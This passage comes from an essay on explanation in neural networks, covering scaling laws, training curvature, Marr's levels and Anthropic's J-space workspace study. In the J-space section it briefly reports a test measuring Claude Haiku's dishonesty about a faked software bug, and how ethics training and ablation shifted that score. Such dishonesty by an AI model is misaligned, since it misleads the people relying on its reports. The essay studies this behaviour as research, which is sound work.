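For the toy network, four traces cover every possible input, and most people would see the pattern in them. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). At one operation per second, a person would need about 4,400 years to read the trace for a single token.

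*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls such a trace the "straightforward explanation" of the output. It is a formal proof that the network $f$ gives the output $y$ on the input $x$, and it exists for every network and every input. The paper adds that the proof is usually neither concise nor illuminating. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate it well on consistency and on following the causal steps but poorly on simplicity, so they count it as a valid but poor explanation.

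Such a trace is a description in the terms used here. Its length is only part of the problem, since even the one-line toy trace doesn't show what the network does on any other input. The toy trace is also a valid deduction from true premises, but as with the flagpole, that isn't enough for an explanation. Its only general premises are the rules of arithmetic, which are the same for every network.

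### The scaling law for language models

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but concede that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it. The best-known empirical law about neural networks compresses the results of more than 400 training runs into five numbers.

In an earlier study at OpenAI, Kaplan, Child, Gray and colleagues (2020) had found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, of the amount of training text and of the computing used. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's width and depth hardly mattered within a wide range. The full report on Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), put size and text into one formula:

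$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of training, which is the average, over the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to each token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. $N$ is the number of parameters (weights), and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training run. The other five symbols are constants that must be fitted to data.

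Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted each term. $E$ is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, which still could not be certain which word comes next. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited text.

To find the five constants, they trained models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the values that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to that of the measured loss. Their measure of closeness squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few unusual runs don't distort the fit. They ran an optimization algorithm from many starting guesses and kept the best result.

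The formula is useful because computing is expensive. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so on a fixed budget $C$ a larger network has to make do with less text. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the best compromise:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates this ratio for exponents of about 0.35. It is 20 if $B$ is 2.85 times $A$.

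For ten times the computing, the exponents from Kaplan's group imply a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the earlier measurements were flawed because Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for shrinking the step size in every training run. A run that stops partway through a long schedule ends with a higher loss than one whose schedule finishes at that point, so training on less text looked worse than it was.

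Hoffmann and colleagues tested their fits by training a new model, Chinchilla. DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, and its training budget was almost 200 times the largest in their fixed-budget experiments. The fits gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of writing. Part of this lead might be spurious, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, and that text might have included some of the test passages.

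### A change of constants

The advice survived this test better than the constants did. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit without having the original data. They recovered 240 training runs from a figure in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the same formula to them. With their constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens is

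$$1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 \approx 1.97.$$

So the network should typically give the right token a probability of about one in seven. The original constants differ but give almost the same loss.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
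| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two predictions differ by less than 3 per cent, but the 2022 fit attributes almost twice as much of the loss to limited text as the 2024 fit does. With the 2022 constants, the best compromise is therefore a smaller network and more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. With the 2024 constants it is about 20, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla and indicated by Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods of estimation. Chinchilla also meets the condition for the best compromise with the 2024 constants, where both sides come to 0.028, but not with the 2022 constants, where they come to 0.029 and 0.041.

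Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. First, the 2022 program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimization algorithm stop too early. A lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed this. The same mistake made the error bars too narrow, since error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Second, the paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the last term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

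The new constants are uncertain too. The standard error of $B$ is 1,293, more than half of $B$. $E$ was supposed to measure how unpredictable text is, yet it rose by 0.12, or four of its standard errors. A good fit evidently doesn't establish what its terms stand for. Epoch AI warns in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a summary of the re-analysis, that many results built on the old constants may need revising, including some of its own.

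### Predicting beyond the data

Developers still use the formula, but the well-known ratio of 20 has a narrower use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also pays each time the model runs, so it may prefer a smaller network trained on far more text. The formula can also estimate that network's loss, so Epoch AI considers the formula more useful than the ratio.

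Extrapolation is less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They chose the ones whose predictions differed most at 300 times the largest training budget in the data. The rival fits gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 on one data set and 146 on another.

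Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, because the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore wrote an algorithm that discards regions of possible constants once it has proved that they can't contain the best fit. On an artificial data set, two fits within 1 per cent of the best still differed by a factor of about 75, and better optimization can't settle which of them is right.

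The form of the equation is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative in which the effects of model size and training text interact instead of adding up. On one full collection of runs, both equations account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss and do about equally well far outside the fitted range. On a more restricted selection from the same collection, the older equation's error far outside the range is six times the alternative's. I'd trust the scaling law to fill gaps between existing runs, but a forecast for a model hundreds of times larger ought to include the whole range of fits.

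### Curvature at the edge of stability

A second empirical law concerns what happens during training. The earlier example of gradient descent on one weight used a step size of $\eta = 0.05$, which multiplies the slope. The loss, $(2w-3)^2$, was a parabola with its lowest point at $w=1.5$. A parabola's slope changes at a constant rate, called its curvature, which is 8 here.

Let $x$ be the distance from the lowest point of a parabola with curvature $a$. The loss above its minimum is $\tfrac12 ax^2$ and the slope is $ax$, so one step of gradient descent gives

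$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1-\eta a)\,x_t, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x_t = (1-\eta a)^t x_0.$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\eta a$ lies between $-1$ and 1, which for a positive curvature means

$$a < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

With a curvature of 8 and a step size of 0.05, the factor is 0.6, so each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance. With a step size of 0.3, the factor is $-1.4$, and the weight jumps from 0.5 to 2.9, then to $-0.46$, moving further from 1.5 with each step.

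Unlike a parabola, the loss of a real network has curvature that differs from one direction to another and changes as the weights move. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). They used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the slope from all the training examples before each step. The sharpness usually rose until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value.

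One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs. At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness threshold is 200. When the sharpness passed this threshold, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a parabola. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then came down again and kept falling over longer stretches, whereas on a parabola it would have kept growing without limit.

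The derivation therefore explains why $2/\eta$ is a special value, but not why the sharpness climbs towards it or why training survives once the sharpness gets there. Cohen and colleagues left both questions open. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports good progress on the second. In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues added one more term to the calculation, the rate at which the curvature changes. With this term, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness until the swings die down. This is a first-order theory of the plateau. Proofs of the climb exist only for simplified networks whose units only multiply and add.

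### Laws or curve fits?

A smooth curve can fit some data points without being a law. Simon and colleagues compare both of these regularities with Kepler's laws and other laws that physicists found before they could explain them. Both regularities deserve the comparison, but for different reasons.

The curvature law has no fitted parameters, because the experimenter's choice of $\eta$ sets the plateau in advance. Cohen and colleagues let the sharpness settle near 200 and then cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. They also tried momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous step. For the standard version of momentum, the parabola calculation gives a threshold of $(2+2m)/\eta$, and the sharpness levelled off there. The pattern also held for eleven networks of various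 designs trained on the photographs, and for a small language model.

There are serious exceptions, however. Sharpening is weaker in very wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. With the loss that language models use, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. A small enough step size avoids the threshold, but training then takes many more steps. One standard image network would have needed at least 16,622 steps at such a size, compared with the 329 it took with a larger one.

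More importantly, hardly anyone trains networks with full-batch gradient descent. The usual method estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Larger steps still tend to lead to lower sharpness, but the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that the step size predicts.

The scaling law covers the way people train large models, but its constants are specific to a particular family of networks and a particular kind of text. Kepler's third law is similarly limited, because its coefficient depends on the body being orbited and so differs between Jupiter's moons and the planets. Its exponents are the same in both cases, though, whereas nobody can yet predict a scaling law's exponents from the data and the design of the network.

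The recommended ratio holds fairly well on other datasets. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that 20 tokens per parameter is also close to optimal for models trained on the Pile, a different dataset from DeepMind's. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiments on web pages and on computer code, and again found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better data lowered the best ratio. They also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their own fit did badly on them.

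Kepler's law holds for Neptune, which is about three times as far from the Sun as Saturn, the most distant planet he knew. Developers want to extrapolate scaling laws much further than that. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) withholds the largest models and checks whether the smaller ones predict their results, which is a fairer test than a close fit.

### Questions the laws leave open

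Even an exact scaling law wouldn't explain why $\alpha$ is about 0.35 and not 0.5. Several theories derive power laws from the structure of the training data, but none reliably predicts the exponents of realistic models. We also couldn't infer from a loss of 1.97 which exam questions Chinchilla can answer, or whether an ability that seems to appear suddenly in larger models really does so. The law predicts the same loss for two networks of the same family and size trained on the same amount of text, even if one is better at arithmetic and the other at French.

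The curvature law also doesn't describe what a network has learned. A network that sorts photographs and one that predicts text can both settle at a sharpness of 200 if they use the same step size.

Neither law describes any particular part of a network. In the scaling law, $N$ is only the total number of weights. The formula gives practically the same loss for a network with a thousand fewer weights than Chinchilla. But if someone deleted a thousand weights from Chinchilla, the damage would depend on what those particular weights did.

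## Functional accounts: what a network computes

If deleting a thousand weights from Chinchilla ruined its arithmetic but didn't affect its French, those weights presumably performed a function that arithmetic depends on, such as carrying a digit from one column to the next. Identifying that function would be a functional account. In another network, quite different weights might perform the same function.

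### Explaining an ability by simpler ones

The usual analysis of such accounts goes back to a 1975 paper by Cummins. An investigator explains what a system can do by listing simpler things it can do and showing how, in the right order, they amount to the original ability. An adding machine, for instance, reads the digits in a column, adds them and any carried 1, writes the last digit of the result, and carries a 1 to the next column if the result is ten or more. To add 47 and 85, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. Then it adds 4, 8 and the carried 1, writes 3 and carries 1 again, which gives 132.

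The order of the steps matters as much as the steps themselves. A machine with the same simple abilities would write 231 if it worked from left to right and also carried to the right.

According to Cummins, analyzing an ability into simpler ones explains more if the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind. For example, adding two single digits takes only a table with a hundred entries, whereas no table could list every possible sum. Explaining addition by an "adding faculty" would fail this test, as does explaining opium's effects by its "dormitive virtue". The analysis can stop once an engineer or a physiologist can explain the remaining abilities directly.

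A part's function also depends on which ability the investigator chooses to explain. In an explanation of how blood circulates, the heart's function is to pump, but in an explanation of how a doctor finds a faulty valve with a stethoscope, its function is to make a noise. Many philosophers find this account too permissive, since hearts evolved because they pump blood, not because they make noise. But the account suits neural networks, where a single weight may contribute to both arithmetic and French.

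### Marr's levels

David Marr thought that the neuroscientists of the 1970s were learning a lot about individual nerve cells but very little about vision. In *Vision*, published in 1982, after his death, he argued that anyone studying an information-processing system has three sets of questions to answer. The first is what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second is how it represents its inputs and outputs and what algorithm takes it from one to the other. The third is what physical hardware carries out the algorithm.

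One of his examples was a cash register, which computes addition. To explain why it should add, Marr listed rules that any customer would insist on. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order of the goods doesn't change the bill, and neither does sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item cancels its price. The rule about piles is nearly enough on its own to require addition, because it makes one bill for everything equal the total of two separate bills. The algorithm could be the column-by-column procedure above or one that uses binary digits, and the hardware could be toothed wheels, transistors, or a person with a pencil.

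It is tempting to line up Marr's levels with the four levels of explanation, with hardware at the bottom as description and computation at the top as theory. But Marr's levels sort questions by the aspect of the system they concern, whereas the levels of explanation sort answers by how much they explain. Each of Marr's levels has room for both a bare description and a theory:

| Marr's level | Description | First-order theory |
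|---|---|---|
| Computation | A list of results, such as 132 for 47 and 85 | The rules of billing, which imply that the register must add |
| Algorithm | A record of the digits written at each step | Carrying, which implies that 999 + 1 takes more steps than 333 + 1 |
| Hardware | The positions of the wheels before and after | A peg on each wheel that pushes the next one round, which implies that the handle is hardest to turn when many wheels pass 9 together |

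A second-order theory is also possible. Carrying gives correct sums because ten in one column is worth the same as one in the next, and it fails when the machine runs out of columns. For example, a register with three wheels turns 999 + 1 into 000.

Ron McClamrock pointed out in 1991 that Marr's questions apply to a whole brain, to one nerve cell, and to anything in between, so Marr's levels aren't levels of size.

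In 2023 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked Marr's first question about language models. They reasoned that the problem a model is trained to solve is predicting likely text, whatever its users later want from it. If so, it should make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even in tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with the answer. One such task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Their functional theory implied an empirical law, which they could test without looking inside the network.

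### Moore's sealed boxes

But behaviour alone can't show which procedure a system uses. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, made this precise in 1956. He imagined an experimenter with a sealed box that has a finite number of internal states. At each step the experimenter puts in a symbol, and the box changes state and outputs a symbol. Moore asked how much the experimenter could learn about the inside of the box this way.

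Suppose two machines each output a 1 whenever the number of 1s received so far is odd. The smaller has two states, even and odd, and switches between them each time a 1 arrives. The larger has four states and counts the 1s from 0 to 3, then starts again at 0. It outputs a 1 in states 1 and 3.

| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | odd | even | even | odd |
| Four-state machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
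| Output of both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs agree on every possible sequence, but the four-state machine also tracks whether the number of 1s is a multiple of four, which never affects its output.

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can rule out every machine with different behaviour. A two-state machine that jammed at the millionth input would pass any shorter test. If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and the machine can always get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment establishes how the machine will behave, but not whether it has redundant states.

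Neural networks have the same problem. The toy network described earlier detects whether its inputs $a$ and $b$ differ by computing the left-hand formula below. A second network, also with two hidden units, computes the right-hand one:

$$a+b-2\max(0,\,a+b-1) \qquad\qquad \max(0,\,a-b)+\max(0,\,b-a)$$

Both networks give the right answer for all four pairs of 0s and 1s. But the one on the left counts the 1s and corrects the total if there are two, while the one on the right checks whether either input exceeds the other. They therefore fail on different inputs if someone deletes the second hidden unit from each. The left-hand network gives 2 when both inputs are 1, and the right-hand network gives 0 when only $b$ is 1.

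Moore's experimenter wasn't allowed to open the box. Anyone with a network's weights can look inside, so his result doesn't rule out discovering the network's procedure, but it does mean that claims about the procedure need internal evidence. For example, the "broked" errors can't establish that Rumelhart and McClelland's network contained a rule for adding "-ed", because a network without one could have made the same errors.

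### Do functional accounts need mechanisms?

Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisation. In the 1960s and 1970s Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used this idea to argue that psychology doesn't depend on the study of the brain. In Fodor's example, coins, banknotes and cheques are all money and follow the same economic laws, though they have little in common physically. A physical description of a coin would leave out what makes it money. Putnam and Fodor argued that a functional account of the mind can likewise be complete without mentioning nerve cells.

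In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional accounts are sketches of mechanisms with some of the parts left out. The claim that a machine adds by carrying, for example, is false if nothing inside the machine does the carrying, however many sums the claim predicts. Filling in the missing parts turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. On this view, multiple realisation means only that one sketch can fit several mechanisms.

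Daniel Weiskopf objected that a good psychological model may have components that don't match any distinct part of the brain. Similarly, a neural network that adds numbers could spread the carrying step over thousands of units, each of which also does other things. Piccinini and Craver can accept this if they count a scattered collection of units as a "part", but then it is less clear what their requirement rules out.

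Marr's levels separate what a cash register computes from how it computes it. The rules of billing imply that the register must add, however its wheels work. The claim that it adds by carrying is about its internal workings, and Moore's result means that correct sums can't confirm it. So Piccinini and Craver seem to be right about procedural claims.

William Bechtel argued in 1994 that levels should be defined in terms of mechanisms. On his account, the parts of a mechanism are one level below the whole, and their own parts are one level below that. In an adding machine, for example, the wheels are one level below the machine, and their teeth are one level below the wheels. Similarly, a mouse finds its way through a maze with the help of its hippocampus, a brain region that relies on connections between nerve cells, which in turn rely on receptor molecules.

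Bechtel used this idea to criticize both of the main ways of modelling thought at the time. In his view, models that manipulate symbols were inspired by too high a level, and models built from simplified nerve cells by too low a level. If there was a distinctly cognitive level in between, its principles of organization still had to be found. Researchers who look inside language models today often work at a scale like this, studying patterns of activation that spread over many units and seem to stand for a concept.

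### A global workspace in Claude

One ambitious functional account borrows a role from brain science, the "global workspace". In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialized processes that work separately and unconsciously, and a shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them, so a person can talk about those contents, hold them in mind and reason with them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of an image that pops into someone's head, and contrasts it with the brain activity that controls breathing.

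In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activations with this role in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They began with people's ability to put the contents of the workspace into words, which is one part of the role.

For each token, a model like Claude has a long list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A small change to this list at one layer affects the list at the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. The rates of change form a matrix known as a Jacobian. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the average matrix for that layer is

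$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where the average runs over pairs of tokens in a thousand texts. A further matrix, $W_U$, converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ therefore belongs to one token, and gives the pattern of activation that, on average, makes Claude more likely to produce that token now or later. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. Gurnee and colleagues named this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Their "J-space" consists of the activations that a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25, can add up to.

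The J-lens can detect concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained the pattern for "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time.

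They also tested whether other activations would have worked as well. For 90 such prompts, they found the pattern for the unspoken concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied the concept. They then split this pattern into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The success rate for the remainder fell to 6 per cent when they also held the concept's J-space activations at their original values.

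Not every task depends on the J-space. In another experiment Sonnet read a passage in Spanish that never named its language, followed by a question or an instruction. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
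| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to direct questions nearly always followed the swap, while output on the other two tasks hardly changed. Sonnet must therefore also carry information about the language in some form that the swap didn't affect. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens patterns at each token across many layers. The model then almost always failed questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, but its scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed.

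They infer from these results that the J-space has the role of a global workspace. This led them to predict that if the same activations serve both speech and silent reasoning, training Claude to say something in one situation should affect what it does in another. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests without any interruption, its average score for dishonesty about a faked software bug fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. A description of the J-space would not have led anyone to expect this, so the functional account has some claim to be a theory.

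### Is it really a workspace?

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* argues that the J-lens measures little more than what a model is disposed to report. According to the essay, Gurnee and colleagues kept the features of a workspace that naturally accompany reportability and dropped most of the others, such as separate modules and signals that loop back. If so, their results follow from how they chose the activations.

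This objection is fair for some of the evidence, because a pattern chosen for its effect on Claude's words should be expected to change those words. It is less convincing for the spider example. The J-lens pattern for "spider" is the one that makes the word "spider" more likely, and that definition does not imply that replacing it with the pattern for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. The "spider" pattern could have contained a trace of the answer "8", but Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept worked best at earlier layers than those where swapping the answer worked best.

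Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond. Their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) differ over how far the comparison holds. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace. In some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the two aren't always as easy to separate as in Claude.

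Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The first is that some of a model's activations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. The second, bolder claim is that these activations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but no proof. The third and boldest is that the stream has the full structure of Baars's theory, in which a workspace connects separate modules and sends the same information to all of them. Nobody has shown that Claude has such modules.

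The evidence for broadcasting is also mixed. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a single swap, such as China for France, would carry over to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Some of the failures may be due to the J-lens, which has patterns only for single tokens and can miss a concept that Claude represents in another way.

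Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, are more enthusiastic. But they point out that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a language model calculates each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. They also asked for evidence of "ignition", the all-or-nothing way something enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed Claude blends of two country names in varying proportions. The activations in the early layers reflected the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they stayed close to one country or the other. This fits the theory, but The Intrinsic Perspective notes that it would also happen in any network that has to settle on one reading of an ambiguous input.

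In Piccinini and Craver's terms, the workspace account is still a sketch of a mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, but they have identified some of the parts that pass on its contents. These are attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. In one test, they inserted a concept into the activations and asked Claude what it detected. Disabling a selected 1 per cent of the heads in the relevant layers lowered the rate of correct answers from 54 to 9 per cent, whereas disabling randomly chosen heads did not cause a similar drop.

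### Why the role doesn't settle the question of experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". A mental state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for someone in pain. Access consciousness is defined by function, and Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found something analogous to it in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. *J-Space*, Hugging Face's explanation of the work for a wider audience, concludes that the finding does not settle that question.

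Whether a workspace would be enough for experience depends on whether experience is multiply realisable. Dehaene and Naccache think conscious information is simply information that has entered a global workspace, so a machine with the right organization could be conscious too. But they doubt that Claude has anything like a human sense of self, since it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Other researchers believe that experience requires living cells or a body to regulate. If they are right, two systems could have the same kind of workspace and differ completely in what they feel. No swap or deletion in the J-space can decide between these views, because both predict the same outputs.

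Butlin and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the theory. Neuroscientists developed it by comparing conscious with unconscious processing in people. Such comparisons can't reveal conditions that are present in both, such as having a living brain, even if experience depends on them.

Claude's own statements are not much help in determining whether it has experiences. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, its answers became flat and mechanical. So did its descriptions of how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. Claude seems to rely on the J-space to describe anyone's experience, and it could produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experience of its own.

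## Mechanistic accounts: how the parts produce the behaviour

A mechanism consists of parts, the operations they carry out, and the organization that makes them work together. In a bicycle, the pedals turn a toothed ring, the ring pulls a chain, and the chain turns the back wheel. If the chain comes off, the bicycle still has all its parts, but they are no longer organized so that pedalling turns the wheel.

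In a neural network, the parts can be single units, attention heads, or patterns of activation spread over many units. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how these parts produce the network's behaviour. Researchers in the field call a group of parts that carries out a task a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a list of the patterns in a network describes each one in isolation, but much of the network's behaviour comes from their interactions across layers. Researchers therefore usually draw a circuit as a graph, with arrows showing how one part affects another.

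### Testing a mechanism by interfering with it

Anyone can draw arrows on a diagram, so the account needs a test. The usual one is to change an activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. The two toy networks that detect whether $a$ and $b$ differ can serve as an example again:

$$a+b-2\max(0,\,a+b-1) \qquad\qquad \max(0,\,a-b)+\max(0,\,b-a)$$

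With both inputs at 1, each network outputs 0. Suppose we run each network on these inputs but set its first hidden unit to the activation it would have for $a=1$ and $b=0$, which is 1 in both networks. The left-hand network then outputs $1-2=-1$, and the right-hand one outputs $1+0=1$. The intervention distinguishes two procedures that ordinarily give the same outputs for all inputs of 0s and 1s.

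Researchers call this kind of swap patching. Ablation is a cruder alternative that deletes the activation by setting it to zero or to its average. It can mislead, because the later layers may receive combinations of activations that never occur in normal use and fail for that reason. A good test therefore also involves deleting other parts for comparison and checking whether the supposed mechanism can produce the behaviour on its own.

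### Addition on a circle

The best-studied mechanism in a trained network performs modular addition, the way people add hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock it is three, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to add modulo 113. Their main network had one layer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually gave the right answer for nearly all the rest, so it could not simply have memorized the answers.

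Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure from the weights. First the network converts each number $a$ into the pair $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes. The network does this for several frequencies at once. Its attention heads and hidden units then combine the points for $a$ and $b$ according to a school identity,

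$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and a similar one for the sine. This turns addition into rotation. The last set of weights compares the result with every candidate answer $c$, using the same kind of identity, and adds up the frequencies. With $p$ for the modulus, the score of each candidate is

$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine is 1. For $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the right answer is 1, and the scores are as follows.

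| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=1,2$ | $k=1,2,3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough here, since the right answer leads by 0.38. With $p=113$ the points are much closer together on the circle, so the best wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or 0.998, and the lead shrinks to 0.0015. Choosing another frequency doesn't help, because it only changes which wrong answers come close. With $k=14$ they are the two that are 8 away from the right answer, since $14 \times 8 = 112$, one step short of a full turn.

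Combining frequencies increases the right answer's lead. At $k=35$, the answers 8 away from the right one score −0.99, which cancels their high score at $k=14$. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 away, score 2.59, a lead more than 1,500 times as large as with one frequency. The network turns scores into probabilities with an exponential formula, so a single-frequency network could make up for its tiny lead by multiplying all its scores by about 10,000. But this would require very large weights, which the training procedure penalized.

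### The evidence from ablation

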